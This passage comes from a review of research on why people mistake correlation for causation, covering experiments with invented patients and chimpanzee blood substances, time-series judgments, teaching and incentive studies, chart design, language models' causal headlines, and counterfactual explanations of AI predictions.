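This defense has two weaknesses. A participant who doesn't know why some patients were treated and others weren't could just as well suppose that the treated ones were healthier, in which case equal recovery rates would mean that the drug did harm. And even if the treated patients were sicker, the recovery rates would be equal only if the drug's benefit almost exactly offset their disadvantage, which is possible but would be quite a coincidence.

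The explanations people chose also count against the idea that they worked out their ratings from a difference between the groups. A difference in immune systems could make an effective drug look useless, but an illness that clears up by itself should do so in treated patients too. People who chose spontaneous recovery should therefore have rated the drug lower than those who chose strong immunity. But their ratings were similar, averaging 40 and 38 when most patients took the drug, and 21 and 24 when half did. Even if the drug cured treated patients before they could recover on their own, a larger share of them than of untreated patients should have recovered, unless the drug worked only on people who would have recovered anyway.

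### When a coin decides who gets the drug

If people give high ratings because they believe the treated patients were sicker, the ratings should fall when they learn that a coin toss decided who got the drug. Barreiro and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 260 people each. In the first, half of the participants read about the coin toss and watched an animation of it before every patient. In the second, the coin-toss group also read that random assignment spreads other influences on recovery equally between the groups. They then had to identify the purpose of random assignment from several options, and the 26 people who failed could not continue. The comparison group in each experiment read ordinary instructions. Everyone saw 48 headache patients, and 18 of the 24 in each group recovered.

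| | Ordinary instructions | Told about the coin |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: average rating, 0 to 100 | 53 | 55 |
| First experiment: credited the drug wholly or partly for treated recoveries | 73% | 75% |
| Second experiment: average rating, 0 to 100 | 48 | 50 |
| Second experiment: credited the drug wholly or partly for treated recoveries | 64% | 68% |

Knowing about the coin changed neither the ratings nor the explanations. The spread of the ratings makes a true reduction of more than about five points unlikely in either experiment. Excluding people who failed the question should, if anything, have left more careful reasoners in the group that knew about the coin. The one-sided scale may have hidden a small effect, since in the experiments with the light, making the light and shocks less common lowered the average by 22 points on the two-sided scale but only 14 on the one-sided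 scale. But participants chose their explanations from a list, which doesn't have this problem, and those did not change either.

Participants who answered the question correctly may not have been able to use what they had learned. They had just read the answer in slightly different words, and someone can recognize the purpose of random assignment without seeing what it implies about 18 untreated patients who got better. The experiments therefore show that the information did not help, but not whether people who fully understood it would have given lower ratings.

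Another result from Barreiro and colleagues is stronger evidence against the hidden-cause defense. In both experiments, nearly nine in ten participants attributed the untreated recoveries to the natural course of the illness. Headaches pass whether or not a person takes a pill, so most participants had not named any difference between the groups that assigning the drug by coin toss would remove. They still rated the drug at around 50. For these people at least, the rating probably did not come from a belief that treated patients were sicker.

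Barreiro and colleagues point out another assumption that random assignment would not rule out. People may think that a strong immune system only boosts the drug's effect and cannot produce recovery by itself. But that does not explain why untreated patients recovered. A better defense is that 48 patients is a small sample. With uniform priors, their records favor no link over a link by only about 2 to 1. A participant who began with even odds should still give the drug a one in three chance of having some effect, and one who already trusted medicines should give it a higher chance. Assigning treatment by coin toss does not weaken this defense, because it makes the comparison fair but does not add patients.

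In both experiments, people who credited recoveries after treatment entirely to something other than the drug rated the drug lowest. Thinking of other causes could prevent the illusion, but people who already believed in the drug could equally have chosen explanations to match. The second explanation is especially plausible for the first experiment, where everyone rated the drug before explaining the recoveries.

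Two experiments that Barreiro and colleagues describe suggest that giving people another possible cause, rather than leaving them to think of one, can lower their ratings of the first. Vadillo and colleagues asked people to stop flashes on a screen with a joystick that did nothing. Those who also saw asterisks, which they knew would end the flashes at once, rated the joystick as less effective. MacFarlane and colleagues asked people to bid for a multivitamin. Those who saw how users and nonusers had fared, and read that modern diets already provide enough vitamins, offered less than those who read only general information. These bidders received both the figures and the explanation, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

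Teaching people to compare the two recovery rates also helps. *Individual differences in the evolution of causal illusions* describes workshops that stressed how often the outcome occurs without the candidate cause. Students who attended them had weaker illusions, even in tasks where they could not choose which cases to see. In those tasks they saw the same cases as everyone else, so the workshops must have changed either how they used the evidence or what they thought the experimenter wanted. If the workshops changed how they used the evidence, their original ratings were probably mistakes they could correct.

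### What would settle the question

Participants in these experiments estimate how many patients recover with the drug and how many recover without it. They do not usually estimate how many of the treated patients would have recovered without the drug, the number the hidden-cause defense depends on. An experimenter could ask for that number before asking for a rating on a two-sided scale. The experimenter would tell some participants that a coin flip determined who got the drug, others that doctors had treated the sickest patients, and others that doctors had treated the healthiest.

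Suppose a participant says that 75 of 100 treated patients recovered and that the same 75 would have recovered without the drug. If he then says that the drug caused recovery, he contradicts himself, and no assumption about hidden causes can justify his answer. Many such answers would favor the associative view or the theories in which people give too much weight to cell A.

If people with high ratings instead say that only 50 of the treated patients would have recovered anyway, their ratings follow from what they believe. That belief is reasonable if they were told that doctors treated the sickest patients, but it has no basis if they were told that a coin flip decided who was treated. People who reason this way should also give negative ratings when told that doctors treated the healthiest patients, because equal recovery rates would then suggest that the drug harmed patients.

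If the defense based on limited data is right, ratings should move toward zero as people see more patients, provided a coin decided who was treated and recovery rates stay equal. Showing some groups ten times as many patients would test this. Presenting the same records as describing either a medicine or something people don't expect to work would show the effect of prior beliefs most clearly. Faith in medicine can't be the only source of the illusion, because people also form it about a light and electric shocks. To find out whether being asked the question leads participants to expect an effect, the experimenter could tell some of them that the scientists had picked the chemical at random from a shelf.

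## Whether people cannot separate association from causation or merely do not

A person who reads a correlation as a cause may be unable to tell the two apart, or may be able to but fail to do it. Someone who has the ability may need only a reminder or a reason to try, whereas someone who lacks it needs teaching or an easier problem.

### Observing and intervening

In *Seeing Versus Doing*, Waldmann and Hagmayer (2005) tested whether people who had only observed a system could predict what an intervention would do to it. In one of their four experiments, 48 students read about three invented substances in the blood of chimpanzees, called sonin, pixin and xanthan. Half learned that pixin was thought to cause the other two. The other half learned of a chain in which sonin causes pixin and pixin causes xanthan.

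All the students then studied the same records of 20 chimpanzees. Xanthan was high in eight of the ten animals with high sonin and in two of the ten with normal sonin. Finally, the students imagined 20 new chimpanzees and estimated how many would have high xanthan. In some questions a doctor had only measured the animals' sonin, and in others he had raised or lowered it with an injection.

If sonin starts the chain, raising it should raise xanthan too. But if pixin causes both, changing sonin does nothing to xanthan. Pixin is high in half of the animals, and xanthan is high in 90% of those and 10% of the rest, so the expected number is

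20 × (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 10

whichever way the doctor changes the sonin.

| Estimated number with high xanthan (correct answer) | Sonin measured as high | Sonin measured as normal | Sonin raised | Sonin lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixin causes both | 14.8 (16) | 3.3 (4) | 9.0 (10) | 6.3 (10) |
| Sonin → pixin → xanthan | 13.7 (16) | 3.1 (4) | 14.0 (16) | 3.1 (4) |

The two groups saw identical records and gave similar answers about sonin that had been measured, but very different answers about sonin that had been raised. A learner who had stored only the strength of the association would have given the same answer to both kinds of question. Waldmann, Hagmayer and Blaisdell (2006) argue more generally in *Beyond the Information Given* that people who knew only which events go together could not understand the difference between a causal relation and a spurious one.

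When pixin caused both substances, the students still expected more animals to have high xanthan after the doctor raised sonin than after he lowered it, though they should have expected no difference. Waldmann and Hagmayer suspect that students had trouble imagining what happens when a doctor lowers a level that is already normal. Some students may also have kept treating sonin as a cause. But the difference they expected was only about a quarter as large as the one they expected between animals with high and normal measured sonin.

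Waldmann and Hagmayer describe a 2005 study in which Steven Sloman and David Lagnado found a similar distinction using verbal problems. People read that A usually causes B, that B usually causes C, and that A and C had both happened. When they then imagined that B had not happened, they were more likely to infer that A had happened if someone had prevented B than if an observer had merely noticed that B was absent. This makes sense because if B is absent on its own, A probably didn't happen, but if someone prevented B, its absence isn't evidence about A.

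Young children show some of the same understanding. In a 2001 study by Alison Gopnik and colleagues, children who could intervene chose real causes over events that were only associated with the outcome. In a 2004 study, preschoolers worked out simple causal structures by watching the effects of interventions. Ambuehl and colleagues report such successes in children as young as four.

Causal chains are harder for children. *Children's Use of Interventions to Learn Causal Structure* (2016) reports that children could use interventions to identify one only from the age of six or seven. Older children also chose more informative interventions, but children did just as well when they did not choose or carry out the interventions themselves.

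People can sometimes detect a spurious cause without intervening, by holding a second possible cause constant. Psychologists including Barbara Spellman (1996) have proposed that people do this when they judge how strong a cause is. In the ice cream example, this would mean comparing hot days only with other hot days. Waldmann and Hagmayer point out that the method works only when the second factor is an alternative cause of the outcome. If a pill cures headaches by relaxing the neck, someone who compared only patients with equally relaxed necks would conclude that the pill does nothing.

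People had considerable help in all these tasks. Waldmann and Hagmayer's students could look at a diagram of the causes, which readers of a news report seldom have, and only needed to work out what followed from it.

### Trends and hidden causes

Trends can create a correlation between unrelated things, such as sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London, and they can also hide whether one thing raises or lowers another. Soo and Rottman, in *Causal Strength Induction From Time Series Data*, give the example of oil prices and the American economy. Both have generally risen, although a rise in the price of oil makes the economy shrink in the short run. Some invented figures, in arbitrary units, show how this can happen.

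| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil price | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Economic output | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

Output tends to be higher in months when oil is expensive, with a correlation of 0.41. But from one month to the next, output always moves in the opposite direction to the oil price, and the monthly changes have a correlation of −1. Soo and Rottman prove that comparing changes in this way removes the influence of a steady trend.

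Their six experiments, published in 2018, found that participants used such changes as well as the overall correlation, and that this made their causal judgments more accurate. Participants relied on changes more when they saw the data in a natural visual form than when they saw numbers. They attended mainly to whether each variable had gone up or down, and less to how far. Without being taught, they were using a rough version of what a statistician would do.

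The correction is incomplete because people still use the overall correlation as well. Soo and Rottman describe a 2015 study by White in which participants followed a patient's blood cell count hour by hour over a day and judged the effect of an injection. Participants credited the injection with raising the count even when the count had started to rise before the injection.

People can also infer a cause that they have not observed. In two experiments in *Causal inference when observed and unobserved causes interact*, people saw a period in which a cause and an effect went together, then a period in which the association was reversed. The two periods partly canceled out, so the overall association was weak. People inferred that something unseen had changed how the cause worked, rather than that the cause did nothing. They could do this when they assumed that the hidden factor was fairly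 stable over time. A reader who overlooks school funding or the weather can therefore still conceive of hidden causes, though the reversal in these experiments gave people a reason to look for one.

### Choosing between rival explanations

Ambuehl and Thysen (2025), in *Choice with Competing Models*, provide the strongest evidence that adults can test causal claims against correlations. In a Zurich laboratory, they asked 414 people to choose how much to invest. In each round, two advisors recommended different amounts, and each explained how he thought the investment affected a bonus. The explanations included two colored counters, which might be on the causal path from investment to bonus, influence the bonus separately, or only be symptoms of something else.

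Participants could check the advisors' explanations by opening any of 18 charts. Some charts showed the correlation between two variables, and others showed it with a third variable held constant. Suppose an advisor claims that the investment affects the bonus only through the yellow counter:

investment → yellow counter → bonus

The investment and the bonus should then be correlated, but the correlation should disappear when the yellow counter is held constant. If it remains, the advisor is wrong. The participants had to work out for themselves what each explanation predicted and which chart would test it.

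On average, participants chose the right advisor in 10 of the 14 rounds that had one, compared with the 7 expected from guessing. Ambuehl and Thysen used a statistical model to estimate participants' strategies. About three fifths of participants consistently rejected wrong explanations, whichever kind of correlation showed they were wrong. Even this group seemed to choose at random in roughly one round in five. Another 24% caught only some kinds of error, and 17.5% made no consistent use of the data.

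Half of the participants opened no more than four of the 18 charts in a typical round, and they concentrated on charts that could distinguish the two explanations. In four additional rounds, both advisors were wrong. Participants opened slightly more charts in those rounds, so they were not just accepting one advisor once they had ruled out the other. Yet only 54% could complete the saying "Correlation does not…", so people can evidently reason about correlation and causation without knowing it.

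The charts made the task easier than learning from experience, because they showed exact correlations with no chance variation. The experimenters also supplied both explanations. A newspaper reader usually gets one explanation and has to think of the alternative, the step that Seifert and colleagues think people skip.

Some people also don't look at evidence that is available. When Ambuehl and Thysen ran pilot experiments online, more than 80% of participants did not open a single chart, apparently because they were rushing to finish. In the laboratory, participants had to open at least two charts during the instructions and stay for at least 75 minutes. Those who opened no charts online can't have misread them, but they were different people from the laboratory participants, so we can't conclude that they could have used the charts.

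### Where people do no better than chance

People do much worse when they have to discover a causal structure by watching. In a 2004 study by Lagnado and Sloman, participants observed 50 cases from a system of three variables and then chose which of five structures had produced them. According to Ambuehl and colleagues, they did no better than chance. Participants in a 2006 study by White also performed at or near chance after reading sentences about which species in a nature reserve had changed together.

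Part of the difficulty lies in the evidence, and a person who can't identify a causal structure from data that fit more than one is not making a mistake. Waldmann and Hagmayer's data on 20 chimpanzees fitted a common cause and a chain equally well, so even a careful student could not have worked out which was right. Data on more chimpanzees would not have helped, because both structures predict that sonin and xanthan are correlated overall but uncorrelated among animals with the same level of pixin. Intervening on sonin would show which structure is right.

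But people also make errors that the data could have prevented. In an earlier experiment on a simple chain, Lagnado and Sloman (2002), in *Learning Causal Structure*, found that observers treated the possible causes as independent of each other and systematically chose the wrong structure. Fernbach and Sloman (2009) found that people judge one link at a time, using whatever evidence is easiest to process. If someone switches on X, and both Y and Z then come on, people tend to conclude that X causes each of them directly, so they add a link from X to Z even when X affects Z only through Y.

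*The Effects of Observation and Intervention* (Kelley and Athy, 2009), a report from a US Army laboratory, describes another kind of failure. Participants did one task in which they observed data and another in which they intervened. The interventions were better evidence about causes, but participants' causal judgments followed the correlations they had observed more than the probabilities in the intervention task. Waldmann and Hagmayer's students did distinguish observation from intervention, but they had a diagram and did not have to combine two sets of evidence.

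Ambuehl and colleagues compare studies in which people succeed with those in which they fail. People do better when they can intervene, when they know the order or timing of events, and when they already know what kinds of things cause what in the domain. They also do better when causes work reliably and each effect has few causes. In a 2015 study by Coenen and colleagues, people who could intervene freely on three variables chose the right causal structure from two options 87% of the time.

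The way people receive the data probably matters too. In a study by Frechette and colleagues, participants saw a list of observations and could take notes, and about three fifths of them could learn and reproduce the structure of three variables. Lagnado and Sloman's observers, by contrast, saw their cases one at a time. Ambuehl and Thysen point out that people may do poorly in such tasks only because they can't extract the correlations from a long series. If someone showed them the correlations, they might still recognize that a causal explanation doesn't fit.

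Intervening helps people identify causes partly because they assume that whatever changes right after they act is the result of their action, an assumption that has little to do with scientific method. In *The Advantage of Timely Intervention* (Lagnado and Sloman, 2004), people who could intervene chose the right causal structure more often than people who only observed. Two of the experiments ruled out the explanation that the interveners had better information, and the last experiment supported the explanation based on timing.

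That assumption is usually right, and people can make it without understanding why interventions are informative. Although it helped people avoid an error in this study, it can also lead them to make the same error. The person who took a pill for his headache was right about the timing, but he did not know what would have happened without the pill.

People may also stop using an ability when a problem becomes too demanding. In a 2025 experiment by Musolff and Zimmermann, participants did not know which of two models determined an outcome. Some received each model's prediction, and others had to calculate it. The second group calculated only the more likely model's prediction, even though they still acknowledged that the other model might be true. A busy reader could likewise admit that two explanations are possible but reason only from the one that seems more likely.

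### Teaching, warnings and money

If people already have the ability and need only a prompt, a short lesson should help. Seifert and colleagues gave their psychology students ten minutes to complete the worksheet about Algebra 2 and well-paid jobs. Its questions covered what would have happened to the workers without the course, how algebra might lead to a better job, and how students who took it might differ from those who didn't. The worksheet also included an explanation of why the causal conclusion was a mistake.

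The students did two exercises before the lesson, immediately after it and a week later, with new topics each time. In one they criticized a news report, and in the other they drew diagrams of possible explanations for a headline such as "Smiling increases longevity."

| Average score | Before | Immediately after | One week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid objections to the causal claim (0 to 4) | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.58 |
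| Different kinds of causal explanation drawn (0 to 4) | 1.68 | 2.44 | 2.40 |
| Rating of the study's support for the claim (1 to 5) | 3.37 | 3.42 | 3.10 |

The students' diagrams improved the most. Before the lesson, 34% drew only one kind of explanation, and afterward none did. The share who gave more than one valid objection rose from 31% to 47%. A week later, the share who rated the study's support above the midpoint had fallen from 48% to 37%.

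All the students received the lesson, so there was no control group. They were also taking a course on research methods, which alone could have made them more critical, although it had not yet covered correlational and experimental studies. Seifert and colleagues acknowledge that the students may have become suspicious of every study, including experiments, which the study did not test. Only 97 of the 240 enrolled students completed all three sessions, but their final course scores were similar to those of the others.

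A longer course may help more. Mueller and Coon taught introductory psychology with extra emphasis on interpreting correlations, and errors fell from 28% to 7% over the term. Their study also compared the same class before and after instruction, so it doesn't separate the effect of that emphasis from the effect of everything else the students learned that term.

Perhaps people would reason well without lessons if they had an incentive to try. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2025), in *Reducing the causal illusion*, tested this with the patient task. Participants decided whether to give a useless drug to each of 30 patients, 70% of whom recovered either way. Some participants could earn a bonus of up to £2 for rating the drug accurately, on top of a £1 basic fee. They lost 2p for every point by which their rating differed from zero, so a rating of 50 cost them £1.

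The first experiment had 200 participants, and those eligible for the bonus learned of it after seeing the patients. The second had 199, and those eligible learned of it beforehand, so it could have led them to leave more patients untreated. The bonus made no detectable difference to the ratings in either experiment. The data were more probable if the bonus had no effect than if it had one, by a factor of about six in the first experiment and about five in the second.

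Ambuehl and Thysen also found that participants who played for three times as much as others, with up to $90 at stake in some choices, chose the right advisor no more often. They conclude that the remaining errors came from limited ability, not lack of motivation.

That conclusion needs a qualification, because people can try hard and still not know what they are leaving out. Vinas and colleagues suggest that their participants believed they were already judging the drug properly. If so, a bonus gave them no reason to change their approach. The participants also had a competing goal, because the instructions still asked them to heal as many patients as possible.

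In a third experiment, Vinas and colleagues offered no bonus. They asked half of the 200 participants to find out whether the drug worked, rather than to cure as many patients as possible. These participants also read that people often mistakenly ignore what happens without treatment, and they learned to compare recovery rates with and without the drug. They rated the useless drug lower than the other half did, but the instructions accounted for only about 4% of the variation in ratings.

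The instructions seem to have worked mainly by changing what people did. Those who read them treated fewer patients and so saw more recoveries without the drug. Once Vinas and colleagues accounted for the amount of treatment, the instructions had no reliable further effect. This analysis can't rule out other influences on both treatment and ratings. The researchers also acknowledge that the instructions changed both the participants' goal and their information, so either change could have produced the effect.

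Better evidence alone is not enough. People still rate useless drugs highly when they see equal numbers of treated and untreated patients, even after random assignment is explained to them. Vinas and colleagues, by contrast, told people which comparison to make.

### When students learn the slogan too well

When fewer people conclude that a correlation is causal, some may instead be wrongly ruling causation out. Stevens and colleagues put their question about mood and social media on an exam taken by 124 introductory psychology students in five classes. Only 6% concluded that one caused the other, and 63% correctly answered that a causal relationship was possible in either direction. The other 31% thought a causal relationship was not possible, and that share ranged from 23% in one class to 46% in another.

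Both instructors had used the phrase "correlation does not equal causation." They had also explained that X might cause Y, Y might cause X, or a third factor might cause both. Stevens and colleagues suspect that the phrase is part of the problem, because students can easily remember it as "correlation means no causation." The version "correlation does not imply causation" can also mislead, because "imply" means "guarantee" in logic but "hint at" in ordinary speech, and a correlation often does hint at a cause.

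The usual examples may make this worse. Teachers like to use the example of ice cream sales and shark attacks, which rise and fall together, because nobody believes that either causes the other. A student who sees only such examples could reasonably infer that correlated things are never causally related. Some students may also have misread the exam option as saying that the study could not establish a cause, which would have been true. One multiple-choice question can't distinguish them from students who misunderstood the concept.

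Hatfield and colleagues (2006) discussed another misunderstanding, the belief that a study's use of a correlation statistic, rather than its design, rules out a causal conclusion. A student who reacts to the word "correlation" without understanding what random assignment adds might accept a causal claim from a survey that compares two averages but reject one from an experiment that reports a correlation.

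Mueller and Coon's 7% error rate therefore doesn't show how many students could tell what a correlation left open.

### Inability, ignorance and non-use

Most of the evidence suggests that people who read about a single study can separate association from causation but don't. Adults can distinguish a level that was only observed from one that somebody set, and they can reject a wrong explanation when they have a rival to compare it with. Seifert and colleagues' students could already draw alternative explanations before the lesson, when the exercise asked for them. A ten-minute lesson also leaves very little time to learn a new way of reasoning, but it is long enough to remind students of one they already have.

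One could answer that thinking of alternative explanations without a prompt is itself an ability, and the one that readers need most. The disagreement is partly about what the word "ability" means. Either way, a person who can judge an alternative once he sees it will benefit from a report that mentions it.

People who learn from a series of cases, by contrast, do seem to be limited in how well they can extract correlations and combine them into a structure, especially when there is a lot of noise and they see each case only briefly. Some people can also compare two recovery rates, and may be willing to, but don't know that they need to find out what happens without the candidate cause. Neither a bonus nor a general warning about correlation would teach them this.

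A better experiment on written reports would randomly assign readers to one of four groups. One group would read the reports and answer without further instructions. A second would first list other possible explanations, a third would first read a list provided by the experimenter, and a fourth would be offered a bonus for accuracy. Each reader would see reports of both surveys and experiments, and could answer that a causal link was established, possible but not established, or ruled out. If listing their own explanations made readers cautious about surveys but not about experiments, they could already separate association from causation. If only the experimenter's list helped, their difficulty would be in thinking of alternatives. Readers who still accepted the causal claim after reading that list would have a difficulty beyond thinking of alternatives.

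For series of cases, the experimenter could show some people the patients one at a time and others the same patients in a table of recovery rates, and tell half of each group which rates to compare. If the table alone eliminated the errors, that would point to a limit on memory or attention. If the errors disappeared only when people with the table were also told which rates to compare, the problem would be that they hadn't known. If a bonus eliminated the errors without the table or the instruction, people would merely not have been trying.

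## How charts, headlines and software explanations should present associations

Someone who reports an association has little control over what readers already believe but can choose the chart, the wording and any accompanying explanation. Researchers have varied some of these choices while keeping the data the same.

### Charts and tables

Suppose a survey finds that students who often eat breakfast tend to have higher grades. A newspaper could report this in a sentence, a bar chart, a line graph or a scatter plot. In *Illusion of Causality in Visualized Data*, Xiong, Shapiro and colleagues (2019) tested whether the format affects what people conclude. In their first experiment, 136 people each saw four associations, one in each format. The topics were breakfast and grades, smoking and lung cancer, spending on sports events and fitness, and Internet Explorer use and homicide. Every display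 used the same 100 invented data points, with labels changed to fit the topic. The sentence and the bar chart split the data into two groups and gave the average for each.

Participants first wrote down what they concluded. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed with a causal statement, for example that students would get higher grades if they ate breakfast more often.

| Format | Average agreement with the causal statement | Wrote a causal conclusion | Wrote a correlational conclusion |
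|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 71 | 39% | 50% |
| Two bars | 77 | 34% | 53% |
| Line | 68 | 18% | 76% |
| Scatterplot | 67 | 21% | 69% |

The agreement figures, which range from 67 to 76, are average ratings, although Seifert and colleagues cite them as the percentage of adults who endorsed the causal claims. An average of 70 could arise even if nobody fully agreed. The written answers show more directly how often people drew a causal conclusion themselves, and most did not.

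Much of the agreement probably came from earlier beliefs. Before the experiment, 21 other people rated how plausible the same causal statements were without seeing any data. Their average ratings ran from 28 for Internet Explorer and homicide to 91 for smoking and cancer, with a mean of 63 across the four topics. In the experiment, the mean across the four formats was 71. The two groups answered slightly different questions, so the eight-point gap only roughly indicates how much the data added. By Xiong and colleagues' measure of effect size, the topic's plausibility mattered about ten times as much as the format.

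A second experiment, with 129 people, examined why the bars had seemed so causal. The displays used bars, lines or dots, had meaningless labels such as X and Y, and divided the data into 2, 8 or 16 groups. Agreement with the causal statement averaged 85 when the data were divided into two groups and 64 when they were divided into 16. Bars received lower ratings overall than lines or dots, so the bars themselves did not explain the earlier result.

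But agreement that X and Y were associated fell by about as much, from 92 to 70. Averaging over large groups makes an association look cleaner by hiding the scatter in the data, so people who saw 16 groups may have doubted the causal statement only because they were less sure of the association. A chart that prevents causal conclusions by obscuring the data is no improvement.

The first experiment is better evidence that format can affect causal conclusions, because format made no reliable difference to agreement about the association in that experiment. Xiong and colleagues suspect that two bars remind people of an experiment with a treatment group and a control group. Two participants mentioned experiments when they saw bars, although the researchers had said that the data came from a survey. Xiong and colleagues think it is too early for firm design guidelines. *Using Counterfactuals to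 Improve Causal Inferences from Visualizations* (2024) adds that causal readings appeared with every type of chart, so avoiding some types will not easily remove them.

In *Causal Priors and Their Influence on Judgements of Causality in Visualized Data*, Wang, Borland and colleagues (2024) measured the influence of earlier beliefs more fully. They asked 92 people, without showing them any charts, how much an increase in one thing would cause an increase in another, for 56 pairs. The scale ran from 1 (no causal relation) to 5. For ice cream sales and shark attacks, 86 people answered 1, while 85 answered 4 or 5 for alcohol and liver disease. Another 229 people then answered the same questions while looking at charts of invented data, in which the association ranged from none to very strong.

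Both the belief and the chart affected the answers. The table gives the ratings that the researchers' statistical model implies for line charts. Without a chart, "weak" pairs had an average rating of about 2.0 and "strong" pairs about 3.7.

| Earlier belief in a causal link | Chart with no association | Chart with the strongest association |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Strong | 3.0 | 4.2 |

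People who saw no association in the chart still gave a rating of about 3 if the link was generally believed. This may be reasonable, because the question was about causation, and a person who knows that alcohol harms the liver need not change his mind over one chart. But a designer can't tell from such ratings what people learned from the chart.

Beliefs can also affect which pattern people notice. Wang, Borland and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualization or Rationalization?*, used scatterplots that could be seen either as a trend or as separate clusters. In a pilot study, ten people split evenly over which pattern stood out in each plot. The researchers then relabeled the plots and showed them to 60 people online and 10 in person. Participants more often reported a trend when the labels named variables that people expected to be causally related. When the pattern conflicted with their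 beliefs, they tended to explain it away by suggesting a hidden third factor or a biased sample. Readers should consider both possibilities for any correlational chart, but participants raised them mainly when they disagreed with the pattern.

*Causal Support* (Kale, Wu and Hullman, 2021) tested whether charts help people weigh rival explanations. In the first experiment, 408 people saw data on who had received a treatment, who carried a gene that causes a disease, and who had become ill. Each person divided 100 votes between the explanation that the treatment protected people and the explanation that it did nothing. Kale and colleagues compared the votes with causal support, the Bayesian measure of how strongly data favor a causal link.

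Some participants saw a table of numbers, others rows of dots, and others bar charts, including two kinds they could rearrange by clicking. With every display, people changed their votes much less than the evidence justified, and no chart was reliably better than the table. They gave too little weight to large samples even when the chart showed each person as a dot. One kind of interactive chart showed the necessary comparison only after a click, and people who never clicked learned almost nothing from it.

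These participants did not see causes too readily. When the evidence was evenly balanced, most groups gave the treatment well under half of their votes. In a second experiment, with 519 people and four possible explanations, most groups also gave too few votes to the one in which the gene affected both the disease and how well the treatment worked. In experiments with invented patients, by contrast, people usually rate useless drugs highly. Kale and colleagues' participants saw totals instead of a series of cases, and they were shown the option that the treatment did nothing. Either could explain the contrast, but the experiment can't show which.

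### Headlines and summaries

Exaggerated news stories usually follow exaggerated press releases, so improving the releases is a promising way to improve the news. Language models can now write the headline or summarize the evidence behind it. Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024), in *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?*, gave three models 100 research abstracts about absurd correlations and asked for a news headline for each. GPT-4o-Mini wrote causal headlines for 35% of the abstracts and Gemini 1.5 Pro for 34%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the fewest, at a rate close to the 22% that an earlier study had found in press releases written by people. Some of these headlines might not mislead anyone. The researchers counted "Balloon Boy Meme Blows Up Fiji's Wind Power" as a direct causal claim, but many readers would take it as a joke.

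The researchers then rewrote the request with the false premise that the abstract had shown a cause. All three models wrote causal headlines more often, and GPT-4o-Mini's rate rose the most. An editor who asks "how does coffee prolong life?" may therefore be more likely to get a causal summary than one who asks what the study found.

In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) gave the same three models a version of the patient task. The researchers wrote 1,000 sets of 20 to 100 patients in which recovery was equally common with and without the treatment. The models received each set as a list and rated the treatment from 0 (not effective) to 100 (totally effective).

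| Model | Average rating | Answers of exactly zero |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 76 | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41 | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 | 21% |

Some of the treatments were real, such as paracetamol for fever, so the models may have rated them highly because of knowledge from outside the list. But the models gave slightly higher ratings to treatments with invented or meaningless names, so such knowledge can't explain the overall result. The scale is a bigger problem. As in many experiments with people, it did not go below zero, so errors could only raise the ratings, and the models may also have avoided extreme answers, as Carro and colleagues acknowledge. Carro and colleagues also included no effective treatments, so they could not test whether the models would have rated those higher.

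Carro and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that models repeat causal language without understanding causation. The experiment is too narrow to support that conclusion, since people who understand causation also give useless drugs high ratings. It does show that these models gave unreliable answers about a simple list of patients. The models are now several generations old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

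*BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.5, on the different task of finding passages in news articles that could bias a reader. Two trained annotators had marked nine kinds of passage in 50 articles, and a third person had settled their disagreements. One kind, labelled illusory correlation, links two events without enough evidence. The paper's example is a report that crime rose by 5% the day after a new mayor took office, followed by the claim that his policies are making the city less safe.

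The researchers used a score that penalizes both missed items and false alarms, with 1 for a perfect match. After seeing ten annotated articles, the models scored between 0.64 and 0.69 for naming the kinds of passage an article contained, compared with 0.75 for the two annotators against each other. But the best model scored 0.22 for locating the passages, compared with 0.50 for the annotators, and the models' average for illusory correlation was 0.18. The models had only one-line definitions and did not use a reasoning mode, so they might do better with more guidance. With this setup, an editor could use a model to flag an article for rereading, but not to find the faulty sentence.

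### Explanations of a software prediction

Suppose a bank's software rejects Tom's loan application, and the bank tells him that the software would have approved it if his salary had been at least £30,000. This is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. It describes the software and can be a poor guide to the world. For example, a program might learn from employees' records that people with expensive haircuts tend to earn more, probably because they can afford them:

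salary → haircut

When someone uses the program, the arrow runs the other way:

haircut entered → predicted salary

The program would have predicted a higher salary for Tom if the user had entered that he got expensive haircuts, but actually getting them would not have raised his pay.

Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested whether people distinguish what would change an AI system's prediction from what would change the real outcome. In their first experiment, 93 people imagined that their friend Tom wanted a higher salary and had asked them for advice, then considered nine factors. An advanced degree and work in the private or public sector might affect pay. Expensive clothes and haircuts, skiing trips and a penthouse apartment are more likely to result from higher pay. The other factors were hours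 of sleep, a smart watch and an office plant.

The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. A control group read only that some factors are related to salary. A prediction group read that an AI system had used these factors to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. An explanation group also read a counterfactual for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

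Everyone then answered two main questions about each factor on a scale from 0 to 100. The prediction question was whether they would expect employees with, say, an office plant to earn more. The causal question was whether they would recommend that Tom get one in the hope of raising his salary.

People in the explanation group recommended the changes more strongly than people in the other two groups, whose recommendations did not differ reliably. Both groups that read about the AI system expected the factors to predict salary better than the control group did, but the explanations did not reliably raise those expectations further. The counterfactual explanations therefore seem to have changed what people thought would happen if Tom acted, without making them think the factors were better predictors.

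The effect was fairly small, and it did not appear for the degree or the employment sector, which people already recommended strongly. A recommendation is also an imperfect measure of belief, because someone might suggest an office plant on the chance that it helps, knowing it would do no harm. The setting may have contributed too, since participants had consulted the system to help Tom and could reasonably have taken its explanations as advice.

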